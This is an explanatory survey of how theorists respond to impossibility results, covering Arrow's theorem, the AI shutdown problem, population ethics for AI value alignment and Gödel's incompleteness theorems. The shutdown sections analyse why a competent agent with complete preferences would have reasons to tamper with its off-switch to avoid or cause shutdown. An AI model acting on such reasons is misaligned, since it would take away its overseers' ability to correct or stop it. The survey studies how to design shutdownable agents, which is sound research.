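# How theorists respond to impossibility results about agents

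## What an impossibility result about agents is

An impossibility result is a proof that a stated set of conditions cannot all hold together. Physicists call such a proof a no-go theorem, and writers on agents use both names. A famous example from the social sciences is Arrow's theorem, about rules for turning many people's preferences into a single social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists conditions that each look mild on their own. The rule should work for any coherent set of individual preferences, it should respect unanimity, no one person's preferences should always prevail, and the social ranking of two alternatives should depend only on how individuals rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, except in the simplest cases, no rule satisfies them all.

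An impossibility result about agents has the same form, but its conditions concern something that acts, such as a person or a machine. Each condition is a premise. Some premises are axioms of rational choice or assumptions that make the modelling easier. Usually at least one is a desideratum, a statement of what people want from the agent, such as that it leave its own off-switch alone. An escape is a proposal that avoids the result's conclusion by making at least one premise false.

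Theorists writing about escapes from impossibility results repeatedly discuss four cases. In the shutdown case, a capable agent with orderly preferences will often have a reason to interfere with its own off-switch. The self-trust case rests on Löb's theorem, which *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises as meaning that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. An agent that reasons by formal proof therefore has trouble justifying trust in its own conclusions. In the case of inferring values, behaviour alone cannot reveal what an agent values, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of what the agent wants and how well it pursues it. The undecidability case starts from Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as never doing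 harm.

### Agents, trajectories and preferences

In these results, an agent is anything whose behaviour theorists can model as if it had beliefs about the world and preferences about what happens in it. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that acts as though it knows rooks are more valuable than knights and wants to checkmate its opponent. The theorems don't depend on whether MuZero really has knowledge or desires.

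At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. Together, the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions that ends when the agent shuts down, and trajectories can differ in length. The agent is rarely certain what will follow from an action, so each action corresponds to a lottery, which assigns probabilities to trajectories. In Thornley's framework, these probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs, right or wrong.

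Preferences rank trajectories and lotteries. Theorists usually start with weak preference, where X ≽ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Any pair falls into one of four cases, depending on whether X ≽ Y and whether Y ≽ X. If only X ≽ Y holds, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If only Y ≽ X holds, it strictly prefers Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written X ~ Y. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap between X and Y.

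Indifference and a gap can look alike from the outside, since in both cases the agent has no strict preference. But a gap survives when one of the options gets slightly better or worse, and indifference never does. Someone indifferent between two ten-pound notes will take whichever one comes with an extra penny. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If one minor tomb at Giza were spared, that person presumably still couldn't say.

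The arguments below rely mainly on two axioms. One is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. If the agent weakly prefers neither, there is a gap, and the agent's preferences are incomplete. Economists commonly assume completeness, though people get by without it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who knows which of five objects they like best doesn't need to rank the other four.

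Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. This implies that indifference is also transitive, so if X ~ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ~ Z, which is not obviously true of people. Suppose someone who takes coffee black is offered 1,000 cups, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the cup before. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Many theorists attribute this to the drinker's palate and choose to keep transitivity as a requirement on ideally rational agents, but a critic can reject that choice.

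A utility function assigns each option a number so that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when X ≻ Y, and u(X) = u(Y) exactly when X ~ Y. Only complete and transitive preferences have such a function. They must be complete because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the numbers can't represent a gap. If only the order matters, any other numbers in the same order work equally well. Under further axioms about lotteries, the sizes of the differences are also meaningful, and the value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that always picks the lottery with the highest average is an expected utility maximizer, and many of the results start from this model of an agent.

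### What the proof settles and what it leaves open

Call the premises A1, A2 and so on up to An. An impossibility proof assumes them all and derives a contradiction. What it establishes is

¬(A1 ∧ A2 ∧ … ∧ An), or equivalently ¬A1 ∨ ¬A2 ∨ … ∨ ¬An.

At least one premise is false of any given agent, but the proof does not show which. The order of the premises has no logical significance, even when an author lists the desideratum last as the thing "refuted". Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results by the mechanism behind the contradiction: deduction, induction, indistinguishability, tradeoffs or intractability. This classification explains why the premises conflict, but it does not identify which one to drop.

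It helps to know whether every premise is needed. If the contradiction would go through without A3, giving up A3 achieves nothing. A recent theorem about AI systems that give advice shows how authors check this. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, consider a defender and an attacker with opposed interests, neither of whom can always compute the best strategy unaided, and an AI adviser that can. They prove that three conditions conflict:

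- The advice always lets the defender work out an optimal strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to do the same.
- The adviser cannot tell the two apart, so both receive the same advice.

The proof relies on the fact that, in almost all games of this type, one side's optimal strategy makes the other side's easy to compute. Mattsson and colleagues then show that any two of the conditions can hold without the third. Private advice to the defender helps only the defender, full public advice helps both sides, and silence helps neither and treats them alike. (The silence example works only if the attacker cannot solve every game alone, which assumes an unproved conjecture about computational difficulty.) Any of the premises could therefore be rejected, and they go on to consider, "axiom by axiom", what to sacrifice. For instance, one could vet users so that only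 defenders get in, or make the advice deliberately imprecise, though commercial pressure works against an adviser that holds back.

A theorem may also depend on premises that its statement leaves out. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, gives an example from particle physics. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five explicit conditions, that the symmetries of space and time can combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way. Most physicists concluded that a nontrivial combination was impossible. A few years later three groups found one, now called supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had assumed that symmetries have a particular mathematical structure, without listing this among their conditions, and the three groups used a more general one. None of the groups was trying to get round the theorem, and their first papers did not mention it.

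Dardashti therefore thinks a theorist can deny more than the assumptions an author numbers. The theorist can deny the goal, the physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, the framework in which the problem is posed, or any background beliefs that the result would overturn. *No-go theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics and physics wiki nLab, makes the similar point that such theorems often serve to expose loopholes because they depend on assumptions. Results about agents also have unnumbered premises, such as the premise that the agent has a single ranking of trajectories.

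### A toy case

Thornley describes an agent whose job is to discover facts. A simplified version with three possible trajectories is enough to produce a contradiction. In L4, the agent runs for a long time and discovers four facts. In L5, it runs for just as long and discovers five. In S, someone shuts it down early.

Its designers want it to be competent, so it should prefer L5 to L4; otherwise they could not rely on it to find the extra fact. They also want it to have no strict preference between S and L4, or between S and L5, because a preference about whether it shuts down early or late would give it a reason to tamper with the off-switch. If the agent's preferences are complete, having no strict preference between two options means being indifferent between them, so S ~ L4 and S ~ L5.

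The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Since S ~ L4, the agent ranks L4 at least as high as S: L4 ≽ S.
2. Since S ~ L5, it ranks S at least as high as L5: S ≽ L5.
3. By transitivity, L4 ≽ L5. But L5 ≻ L4 means precisely that L4 ≽ L5 is false.

In terms of utility the trouble is visible at a glance. Indifference requires u(L4) = u(S) = u(L5), and competence requires u(L5) > u(L4).

If the axioms hold, the agent must lack either neutrality about shutdown or competence. Suppose it is competent. If S is level with L4, then L5 ranks above S, and the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown whenever it can get a fifth fact. If S is level with L5, then S ranks above L4, and the agent has a reason to cause shutdown when it can get at most four facts. If S is anywhere else in the ranking, it is level with neither. Thornley's theorems extend this reasoning to agents with many more options and link the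 preferences to action.

### The moves, on the toy case

One response is to relax an axiom. Without completeness, the designers can read the agent's lack of preference as a gap. The agent then does not rank S above, below or level with either long trajectory, so S ≽ L5 is false and step 2 fails, while L5 ≻ L4 still holds. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have such gaps between trajectories of different lengths. Dropping transitivity would also block the proof, but the agent would then treat S and its alternatives the way the coffee drinker treats neighbouring cups.

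Others keep the axioms and weaken the goal. The designers might require only that the agent never prefer a longer trajectory to a shorter one. Then S ~ L5 ≻ L4 is acceptable, because the agent will sometimes prefer shutdown but never has a reason to resist it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) similarly loosens the usual statement of the problem by dropping the requirement that the agent avoid causing shutdown requests, since it may be acceptable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

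The designers could instead add a normative assumption about which long trajectory is equal to S. If they choose the one with four facts, then S ~ L4, L5 ranks above both, and the ranking is consistent. This ranking also gives the agent a reason to stay switched on for the fifth fact. The choice of four is the designers' own value judgement, which can't be derived from the axioms or the three trajectories.

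A more radical step is to change the model of the agent and describe it by the policy of stopping if someone presses the button and otherwise finding as many facts as possible. This policy never compares S with anything, so transitivity can't be used to derive the contradiction. The contradiction could still return if an observer tries to reconstruct a ranking from the agent's choices.

Restricting the domain keeps both axioms and both wishes but applies them to fewer cases. Suppose the designers build an agent for a task with only one long trajectory, L4, after which there is nothing more to find. Then the only comparison is S ~ L4, and no conflict arises. The corresponding response to Arrow's theorem is to stop requiring the voting rule to handle every coherent set of preferences. How serious a limitation this is depends on whether the excluded cases ever occur.

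Finally, designers can accept the limit. They let the agent prefer L5 to S, admit that it has some reason to avoid early shutdown, and work on making the button hard to tamper with and tampering easy to notice. This differs from weakening the goal because designers still judge the agent by their original wish. An agent that manages to tamper with the button has still failed, and designers have to plan for this residual failure, which remains possible after they accept the limit.

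## Deciding which premise to give up

Each of the six moves blocks the toy contradiction, so we can't choose between them by logic alone. Scientists face the same problem when an experiment contradicts a prediction. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that scientists derive a prediction from a hypothesis together with many other assumptions, for instance about their instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but not necessarily the hypothesis. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to a person's beliefs as a whole, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

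Nineteenth-century astronomers twice had to decide which premise to give up. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they looked for another unknown planet, but there wasn't one, and the false premise turned out to be Newton's theory.

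### A theorem with four conditions

Much of the debate about how to choose comes from population ethics, which asks how to rank possible populations that differ in size and welfare. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, discusses several theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of the simplest has four conditions, which all hold other things being equal:

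- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding more people with lives worth living does not make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: if some people are well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for the same number of people to share a level in between, even one close to the bottom.
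- Egalitarian dominance: of two perfectly equal populations of the same size, the one where everybody has higher welfare is better.

To see the conflict, let 0 stand for a life neither good nor bad, 100 for one with very high welfare, and 1, 2 and 3 for lives barely worth living. Let A be the population that the quality condition guarantees, with everyone at 100.

1. Raise everyone in A to 101 and add a huge crowd at 1. By dominance addition the result, M, is at least as good as A.
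2. Put everyone in M at 2 instead. If the crowd is big enough, inequality aversion makes this population, B, at least as good as M.
3. Raise everyone in B to 3. By egalitarian dominance the result, C, is better than B.
4. Everyone in C has a life barely worth living, so by the quality condition A is at least as good as C.

By transitivity, the first three steps imply that C is better than A, but the fourth step rules this out. Someone who avoids this contradiction by rejecting the quality condition in effect accepts what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.

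### How confident anyone can be in all of them

Suppose someone thinks each of the four conditions is 80 percent likely to be true. That sounds modest, but it is already incoherent. Let p1, …, pn be the probabilities of n premises that cannot all be true. At least one is certainly false, and the probability that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. So

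1 ≤ (1 − p1) + … + (1 − pn) = n − (p1 + … + pn),

which means that p1 + … + pn ≤ n − 1. Four premises can have a total of at most 3, and 4 × 0.8 is 3.2. This takes transitivity for granted. Anyone who doubts it has five premises and a limit of 4, and can just about hold all five at 0.8.

The bound limits only the sum of the probabilities, so someone who gives each of the four premises 0.8 could cut one to 0.6 or all four to 0.75. Which cut is reasonable depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose a person treated the premises as independent before learning of the theorem, then updated on the news that they cannot all be true. If all four started at 0.8, each drops to about 0.66. If the quality condition started at 0.5 and the others at 0.9, most of the total drop falls on the quality condition, the weakest premise, which goes down to about 0.21 while the others go down only to about 0.84.

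### Grounds for choosing

Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, makes a similar case for starting with the least plausible premise. Since the other premises together imply that it is false, they form a valid argument against it. Moberger adds that this argument works only if the other premises are jointly convincing enough. If premises are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 73 percent for three premises but 35 percent for ten.

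Theorists can also consider how much each premise contributes to the proof. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) measure the strength of a condition on voting rules by the share of all conceivable rules that violate it. They divide responsibility for an impossibility among the conditions using the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that averages what each condition adds over every order in which the conditions could be imposed.

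The same calculation works on the toy case. Counting ties, there are 13 complete and transitive rankings of S, L4 and L5. Requiring L5 to be preferred to L4 excludes 8 of them, and requiring indifference between S and L4, or between S and L5, excludes 10 in each case. The competence condition gets 28 percent of the responsibility, and each indifference condition gets 36 percent. Completeness and transitivity get none, but only because the count included only rankings that satisfy both. The figures therefore depend on which rankings one counts as conceivable, and a condition with a large share may still be the one people most want to keep.

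Giving up a premise may have consequences that are not obvious at first. Economists have long compared states of an economy by Pareto's criterion, which ranks one state above another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Mongin and Fleurbaey (2018) explain in *Theorie du choix social et economie normative* that this criterion meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness. It leaves a great many states unranked. In the 1930s economists tried to fill the gaps by asking whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but their proposals produced cycles. Arrow's theorem explains why, because it shows that any way of completing the ranking that keeps the other conditions must break transitivity.

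When a premise is about agents, it also matters whether anyone could build an agent that violates it. Endriss and Schmidtlein remark that logicians choose axioms because they seem obviously true, and social choice theorists because they seem obviously desirable. Some premises about agents instead describe how a machine works, which engineers may be able to change. So Thornley asks of each condition in the shutdown theorems whether designers could create an agent that violates it, and whether that would help. Engineers can't dispose of a moral premise this way. If egalitarian dominance is true, a machine that violates it ranks some populations wrongly.

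### How much a theorem should count for

Theorists can respond to the same proof in very different ways, as they have to Arrow's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followers of the political scientist William Riker conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion, while others find some of Arrow's conditions unreasonable.

In *Axiomatic Social Choice Theory* (1976), the economist Charles Plott wrote that when postulates about collective decisions turn out to conflict, "our philosophical positions must be altered accordingly", a line that Endriss and Schmidtlein quote. In *Rationality and Relevance in Social Choice Theory*, Plott argues that economists can do without the concepts of social preference and social welfare altogether, which would make the collective ranking that Arrow was looking for unnecessary.

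Philippe Mongin was more wary of reading too much into technical results. In *L'axiomatisation et les théories économiques*, Mongin (2003) objects to the notion of axiomatisation that normative economists use. Mongin and Fleurbaey argue that Arrow's theorem reveals a structural limit on collective life only if its conditions are jointly justified for both voting and economics. The independence condition, which keeps other options out of a comparison of two, suits an assembly that votes on motions in pairs. But in Arrow's framework, it also prevents society from considering whether an outcome satisfies one person more than another, which matters a great deal for the distribution of wealth. In *Individual and Social Welfare: A Bayesian Perspective*, Pearce (2021) rejects independence outright and complains that economists who saw the theorem as a disturbing paradox came to regard work on social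 welfare as a dead end.

Plott is right that anyone who held all the conditions has to change something. But Mongin doubts whether anyone had good reason to apply them all to the same subject, and for Arrow's theorem it is far from clear that anyone did. Most social choice theorists now seem to hold a position between these two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that they have moved on from the early negative readings and study the tradeoffs between conditions.

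### Eckersley's five responses

Eckersley discusses AI systems that affect who lives and how well, such as software that allocates doctors' time. He considers five responses to theorems like Arrhenius's.

Small-scale evasion is the claim that present systems make changes too small for the theorems to matter. Eckersley replies that medical software already has to trade length of life against quality of life, and that small decisions can add up. In value learning, the system learns its objective from human feedback, so nobody has to write one down. But if it learns a complete ranking, the theorem applies to that ranking too, and the people giving feedback have the same conflicting intuitions. Theory normalization is the search for an exchange rate between total wellbeing, average wellbeing and the avoidance of suffering. A rate that seems sensible today could go badly wrong if technology allowed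 a far larger population, because total wellbeing might grow until the average hardly counted.

None of these responses gets rid of a premise. The system's ranking still violates one of the conditions, whoever chose it. Designers could openly violate a condition and accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as many philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Moberger cites a joint statement by 29 authors that an adequate population ethics need not avoid that conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much, and prefers the remaining response, which is to treat the impossibility as uncertainty about which populations are better.

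### Why at least two constraints must be uncertain

A system can represent the uncertainty by leaving gaps in its ranking, treating some pairs of populations as incomparable. In the toy case, gaps were enough because the designers wanted an absence of preference. Here, gaps alone don't remove the conflict, because each condition requires one population to be better than another or at least as good, and those requirements conflict given transitivity, whether or not the ranking is complete. Eckersley therefore relaxes the constraints too. If a constraint requires y to be at least as good as x, Eckersley counts it as uncertainly satisfied when the two are incomparable, and as violated only when y is worse.

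A designer who takes this route must leave at least two constraints uncertain. Write x ≼ y for "y is at least as good as x". In a cyclic theorem, the constraints require

w1 ≼ w2 ≼ … ≼ wn ≼ w1,

where the states cannot all be equally good. Suppose that only one constraint is uncertain. The states form a circle, so one can number them to make it the last, which leaves wn and w1 incomparable. The other constraints hold in full, so w1 ≼ w2 ≼ … ≼ wn, and by transitivity w1 ≼ wn. The two states are therefore comparable after all, which is a contradiction.

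For the four populations above, the designer can leave just two pairs incomparable, M with B and A with C, and still rank M at least as high as A, and C above B.

Eckersley's other version uses probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that A is better than C. In a cycle of n constraints, the probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, so no assignment can bring all of them below 1/n. This is the credence bound in another form. With four constraints, at least one has a 25 percent or greater chance of being violated.

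An agent with such a ranking still has to act. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better action or treat incomparable options as equally good. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Treating incomparable options as equally good can leave the agent with an option it ranks below the one it started with. Starting from C, the agent may swap it for A, since it has no preference between them. It may then swap A for M, which is at least as good, and M for B. It now has B, which it ranks below C.

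With probabilities, an agent can follow a more cautious rule, taking the option most likely to be best if its lead is large enough and otherwise asking for supervision. The agent will still sometimes violate a constraint, if only by doing nothing. Eckersley considers these violations worth accepting, partly because of an unproved conjecture that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives.

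### Giving up moral truth

Some philosophers suspect that the conditions conflict because there are no moral truths for them to capture. Jeff McMahan, whom Moberger quotes, thinks that problems in population ethics pose the greatest challenge to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. In *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory*, Cowie (2022) turns this suspicion into an argument that no moral judgments are true.

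It is hard to show that every moral judgment is false just because one of these conditions is. Cowie considers the idea that the conditions are as secure as 1 + 1 = 2, so that nothing in ethics is safe if one of them fails, but this would show only that people lack moral knowledge. Supposing that the conditions explain the rest of morality does not help either, because people could respond by revising their moral views. Cowie's solution is that the conditions are part of the concept of goodness. If that concept contains a contradiction, nothing can be good, just as nothing can be a round square. Cowie finds no single condition that is clearly a better candidate for rejection than the rest, and doubts that denying one is really less counterintuitive than denying all moral truth. Cowie admits that the argument assumes without proof that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths and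 that some of those conflict.

Moberger is unconvinced, and compares the conditions to tickets in a lottery. If there are a trillion tickets and one winner, each ticket will almost certainly lose, yet the claims that each will lose cannot all be true. Nobody infers from this that people are bad at identifying losing tickets. Inconsistency is alarming when the reasons for each claim seem conclusive, as they do for 1 + 1 = 2, but in population ethics they don't. Total utilitarians, who rank populations by total welfare, reject the quality condition, and it would be far-fetched to say that they don't understand the word "good". The conditions also cover all possible populations, so one of them could be nearly true, as Newton's mechanics is, and fail only in unusual cases.

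The same reasoning would also cause serious problems elsewhere in philosophy. Moberger's example is Peter van Inwagen's set of five plausible claims about free will and moral responsibility, which cannot all be true. Philosophers usually respond by looking for the false claim.

An inconsistency among four conditions is more troubling than one among claims about a trillion lottery tickets, because at least one of the four conditions can be no more than 75 percent likely. But this is a reason to doubt a particular condition, and the quality condition is a natural candidate because total utilitarians reject it. That falls far short of a reason to doubt that torture is bad.

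### Whether the mechanism predicts the response

Brcic and Yampolskiy's five mechanisms explain why premises conflict. The last column below gives the response that each mechanism most naturally suggests, though that may not be the right one.

| Mechanism | Why the premises conflict | Example | Natural response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Formal methods cannot settle every truth, especially about themselves | Löb's theorem, Rice's theorem | Settle for less than certainty |
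| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Inferring values from behaviour | Add an assumption |
| Induction | Limited experience fits too many hypotheses | "No free lunch" theorems | Assume more about the problem |
| Tradeoffs | No option is best by every criterion | Arrow's theorem, population ethics | Weaken or drop a criterion |
| Intractability | Finding the answer takes too much time or memory | Limits on imitating deep neural networks with shallow ones | Accept an approximation |

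The prediction works well for indistinguishability, because behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's values and an assumption has to come from somewhere else. But induction needs much the same remedy. Under the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some methods do better once the problems have more structure.

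The other categories are less orderly. Population ethics falls under tradeoffs, but it has prompted all five of Eckersley's responses and Cowie's too. Brcic and Yampolskiy put the difficulty of switching off an intelligent agent under deduction, alongside Löb's theorem, while noting that the results depend on the assumptions. Accepting less than certainty would not help with the toy shutdown case, because the problem there is the agent's preferences.

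Knowing why an impossibility result holds is more useful for ruling out responses than for choosing one. If two hypotheses predict the same data, collecting more of it cannot tell them apart. A faster computer may help with an intractable problem, but it cannot make an undecidable problem decidable.

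## How logicians responded to Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Kurt Gödel published the incompleteness theorems, a pair of impossibility results, in 1931. Logicians have since tried nearly every kind of workaround, and enough time has passed to see what each one achieved.

### The two theorems

The theorems are about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a mechanical procedure can check whether something is a proof in it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. This property is unrelated to the completeness of preferences.

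The first theorem, in a version that J. Barkley Rosser improved in 1936, shows that four conditions conflict:

- The system is formal.
- It can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic.
- It is consistent.
- It is complete.

Even Robinson arithmetic, which has just seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, contains enough arithmetic to meet the second condition. The second theorem replaces completeness with the condition that the system proves its own consistency, and its standard proofs need slightly more arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that adding an unprovable statement as a new axiom does not complete the system, because the enlarged system has unprovable statements of its own.

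Gödel's method was to assign numbers to formulas and proofs, so that arithmetic can describe what a system proves. Let Prov(G) stand for the arithmetical formula that holds exactly when the system F proves the sentence G. Gödel showed how to construct a G for which F proves

G ↔ ¬Prov(G).

Suppose F proves G. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that can be formalised in F, so F also proves Prov(G). But G implies ¬Prov(G), so F proves that too and is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, so G is true. (Rosser's improvement uses a different sentence, which a consistent F can neither prove nor disprove.) One can formalise this argument inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent.

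### What the theorems did to Hilbert's programme

In 1921 the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed to put all of mathematics into a formal system and then prove the system consistent. He wanted the proof to use only "finitary" reasoning about concrete signs, such as the observation that 11 followed by 111 gives the same row of strokes as 111 followed by 11. Critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer objected to reasoning about completed infinities. Hilbert answered that a proof about infinite sets is itself a finite string of symbols, so it might be possible to show by finitary means that no such string ends in 0 = 1.

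John von Neumann, who was working on Hilbert's programme, heard Gödel announce the first theorem in September 1930 and soon derived the second independently. If all finitary reasoning can be formalized in a system, then so can any finitary proof of that system's consistency, which the second theorem rules out. Gödel at first left open whether some finitary methods could not be formalized in the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, nearly everyone has accepted since about 1934 that all the methods Hilbert's school regarded as finitary can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, the standard system obtained by adding induction to Robinson arithmetic.

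Hilbert later also wanted every finitary statement provable in infinitary mathematics to be provable by finitary methods alone. Craig Smoryński argued that the first theorem defeats this aim. If a system S captures finitary mathematics, then infinitary mathematics proves the Gödel sentence of S, but S does not. Michael Detlefsen replied that Hilbert needed only the weaker guarantee that infinitary mathematics never contradicts finitary results. A version of the programme with this weaker goal avoids the problem raised by the first theorem, but the second theorem is still an obstacle to a finitary proof of the guarantee.

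### Proving consistency from outside

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using transfinite induction up to ε0, a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. The principle concerns ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω² and ω^ω. ε0 is the first ordinal beyond the whole series ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), …. Transfinite induction up to ε0 relies on the fact that every decreasing sequence of ordinals below ε0 ends after finitely many steps.

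Gentzen assigned each proof in Peano arithmetic an ordinal below ε0 and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, repeating this step would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. The rest of the argument is finitary because it uses ordinals only as notations, which are finite strings of symbols that can be compared by rule.

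Gentzen accepted the second theorem's conclusion about Peano arithmetic but added to the tools Hilbert had allowed, using induction up to the ordinal ε0 to prove the system's consistency. He considered this principle indisputable, but logicians debate whether it counts as finitary, and someone who seriously doubts Peano arithmetic may doubt it too. The extra assumption is at least small, because Peano arithmetic already proves the corresponding induction for every ordinal below ε0.

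The proof also let logicians measure a system's strength by the ordinal needed to prove its consistency. They have since found such ordinals for much stronger systems. But Walsh (2021) notes in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that this work had not reached full second-order arithmetic, which covers sets of numbers as well as numbers. As systems get stronger, it also becomes harder to say why anyone should trust the induction more than the system itself.

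### Adding consistency again and again

Alan Turing tried to use the second theorem against the first. Anyone who accepts the axioms of a system T has reason to accept that T is consistent, so they can add this as an axiom, Con(T). The new system cannot prove its own consistency, so they can add that as well, and continue along the ordinals:

- T₀ = T
- Tα₊₁ = Tα + Con(Tα)
- at a limit such as ω, Tω combines all the earlier systems.

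Turing's Princeton dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), showed that such a progression can prove any true Π1 sentence by stage ω + 1. A Π1 sentence is a claim that every number passes some mechanical test. Fermat's last theorem is an example, since one can check each candidate solution of xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ by calculation. Gödel's own unprovable sentences are also Π1, so Turing's result seems to overcome much of the limit set by the first theorem.

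The difficulty lies in describing the ordinal. Con(Tω) has to refer to infinitely many axioms through a finite description, and several descriptions fit. A simplified version of Turing's trick lists the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, checks more cases of Fermat's last theorem at each step, and adds 0 = 1 to the list if it finds a counterexample. Because the theorem is true, this description produces exactly the right axioms. If the theorem were false, the list would contain 0 = 1 and the system would be inconsistent. The statement that the system described this way is consistent therefore implies the theorem, and stage ω + 1 includes that statement as an axiom. But nobody could know that the description was right without already knowing that the theorem is true.

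In Turing's set-up, the choice is hidden in the notation for ω + 1 instead of in an explicit list, with the same effect. Turing saw this and wrote, in a passage Walsh quotes, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value". He had also hoped to measure how deep a theorem is by how far along the ordinals one must go to prove it. This measure fails if every true Π1 sentence is provable by ω + 1. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing’s Centenary*, calls the results equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to Turing.

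In 1962 Solomon Feferman went further by replacing the consistency statements with a stronger reflection principle. For each formula φ(x), this principle adds the axiom that, for every number n, if the system proves φ(n), then φ(n) holds. These progressions prove every true sentence of arithmetic at stages below the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Turing's progressions cannot prove even all truths of the form "for every number there is another such that …", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*.

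Feferman's theorem has the same weakness as Turing's. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger give a simpler proof in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) that makes the trick easy to see. For any sentence of arithmetic, they construct an ordering that has no endless descending sequence if and only if the sentence is true. Iterating reflection along this ordering then proves the sentence, but knowing that the ordering has no endless descending sequence amounts to knowing that the sentence is true.

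In *Ordinal logics*, Feferman (1998) describes the choice of representation as crucial and lacking a clear rationale. Later work allowed only representations recognised as ordinals at an earlier stage. This prevents cheating through the choice of representation, but it also makes the procedure mechanical again, so the first incompleteness theorem applies to everything it proves.

Turing's idea of measuring depth has fared better than the completeness theorem. If one fixes a natural notation in advance, the number of iterations tracks the strength of familiar systems. In a version Walsh credits to Lev Beklemishev, Peano arithmetic gets the value ε0, which matches Gentzen's result, and adding the statement that it is consistent raises the value to ε0 × 2. But both Walsh and *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) acknowledge that nobody has found a general definition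 of "natural".

### Weaker arithmetic

Logicians can also avoid the theorems by restricting what a system can express or prove. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete and decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can settle every statement in its language. This language can express that every number is either even or one more than an even number, but not that a number is prime. It is also too weak to describe proofs, so nobody can construct Gödel's sentence in it.

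Alfred Tarski proved that the elementary theory of the real numbers is complete and decidable, even though it includes multiplication as well as addition. Gödel's theorems don't apply to it because its language can't define which real numbers are whole numbers. The same approach works for Euclidean geometry, so theories restricted enough to avoid incompleteness can still cover substantial mathematics.

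Dan Willard found systems of arithmetic that can express statements about their own proofs but to which the second theorem does not apply. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard 2011) describes systems that include an axiom stating their own consistency. Adding such an axiom to an ordinary system of arithmetic makes the system inconsistent. Willard's systems remain consistent because they prove so little about how large numbers get. Some can prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two have a product.

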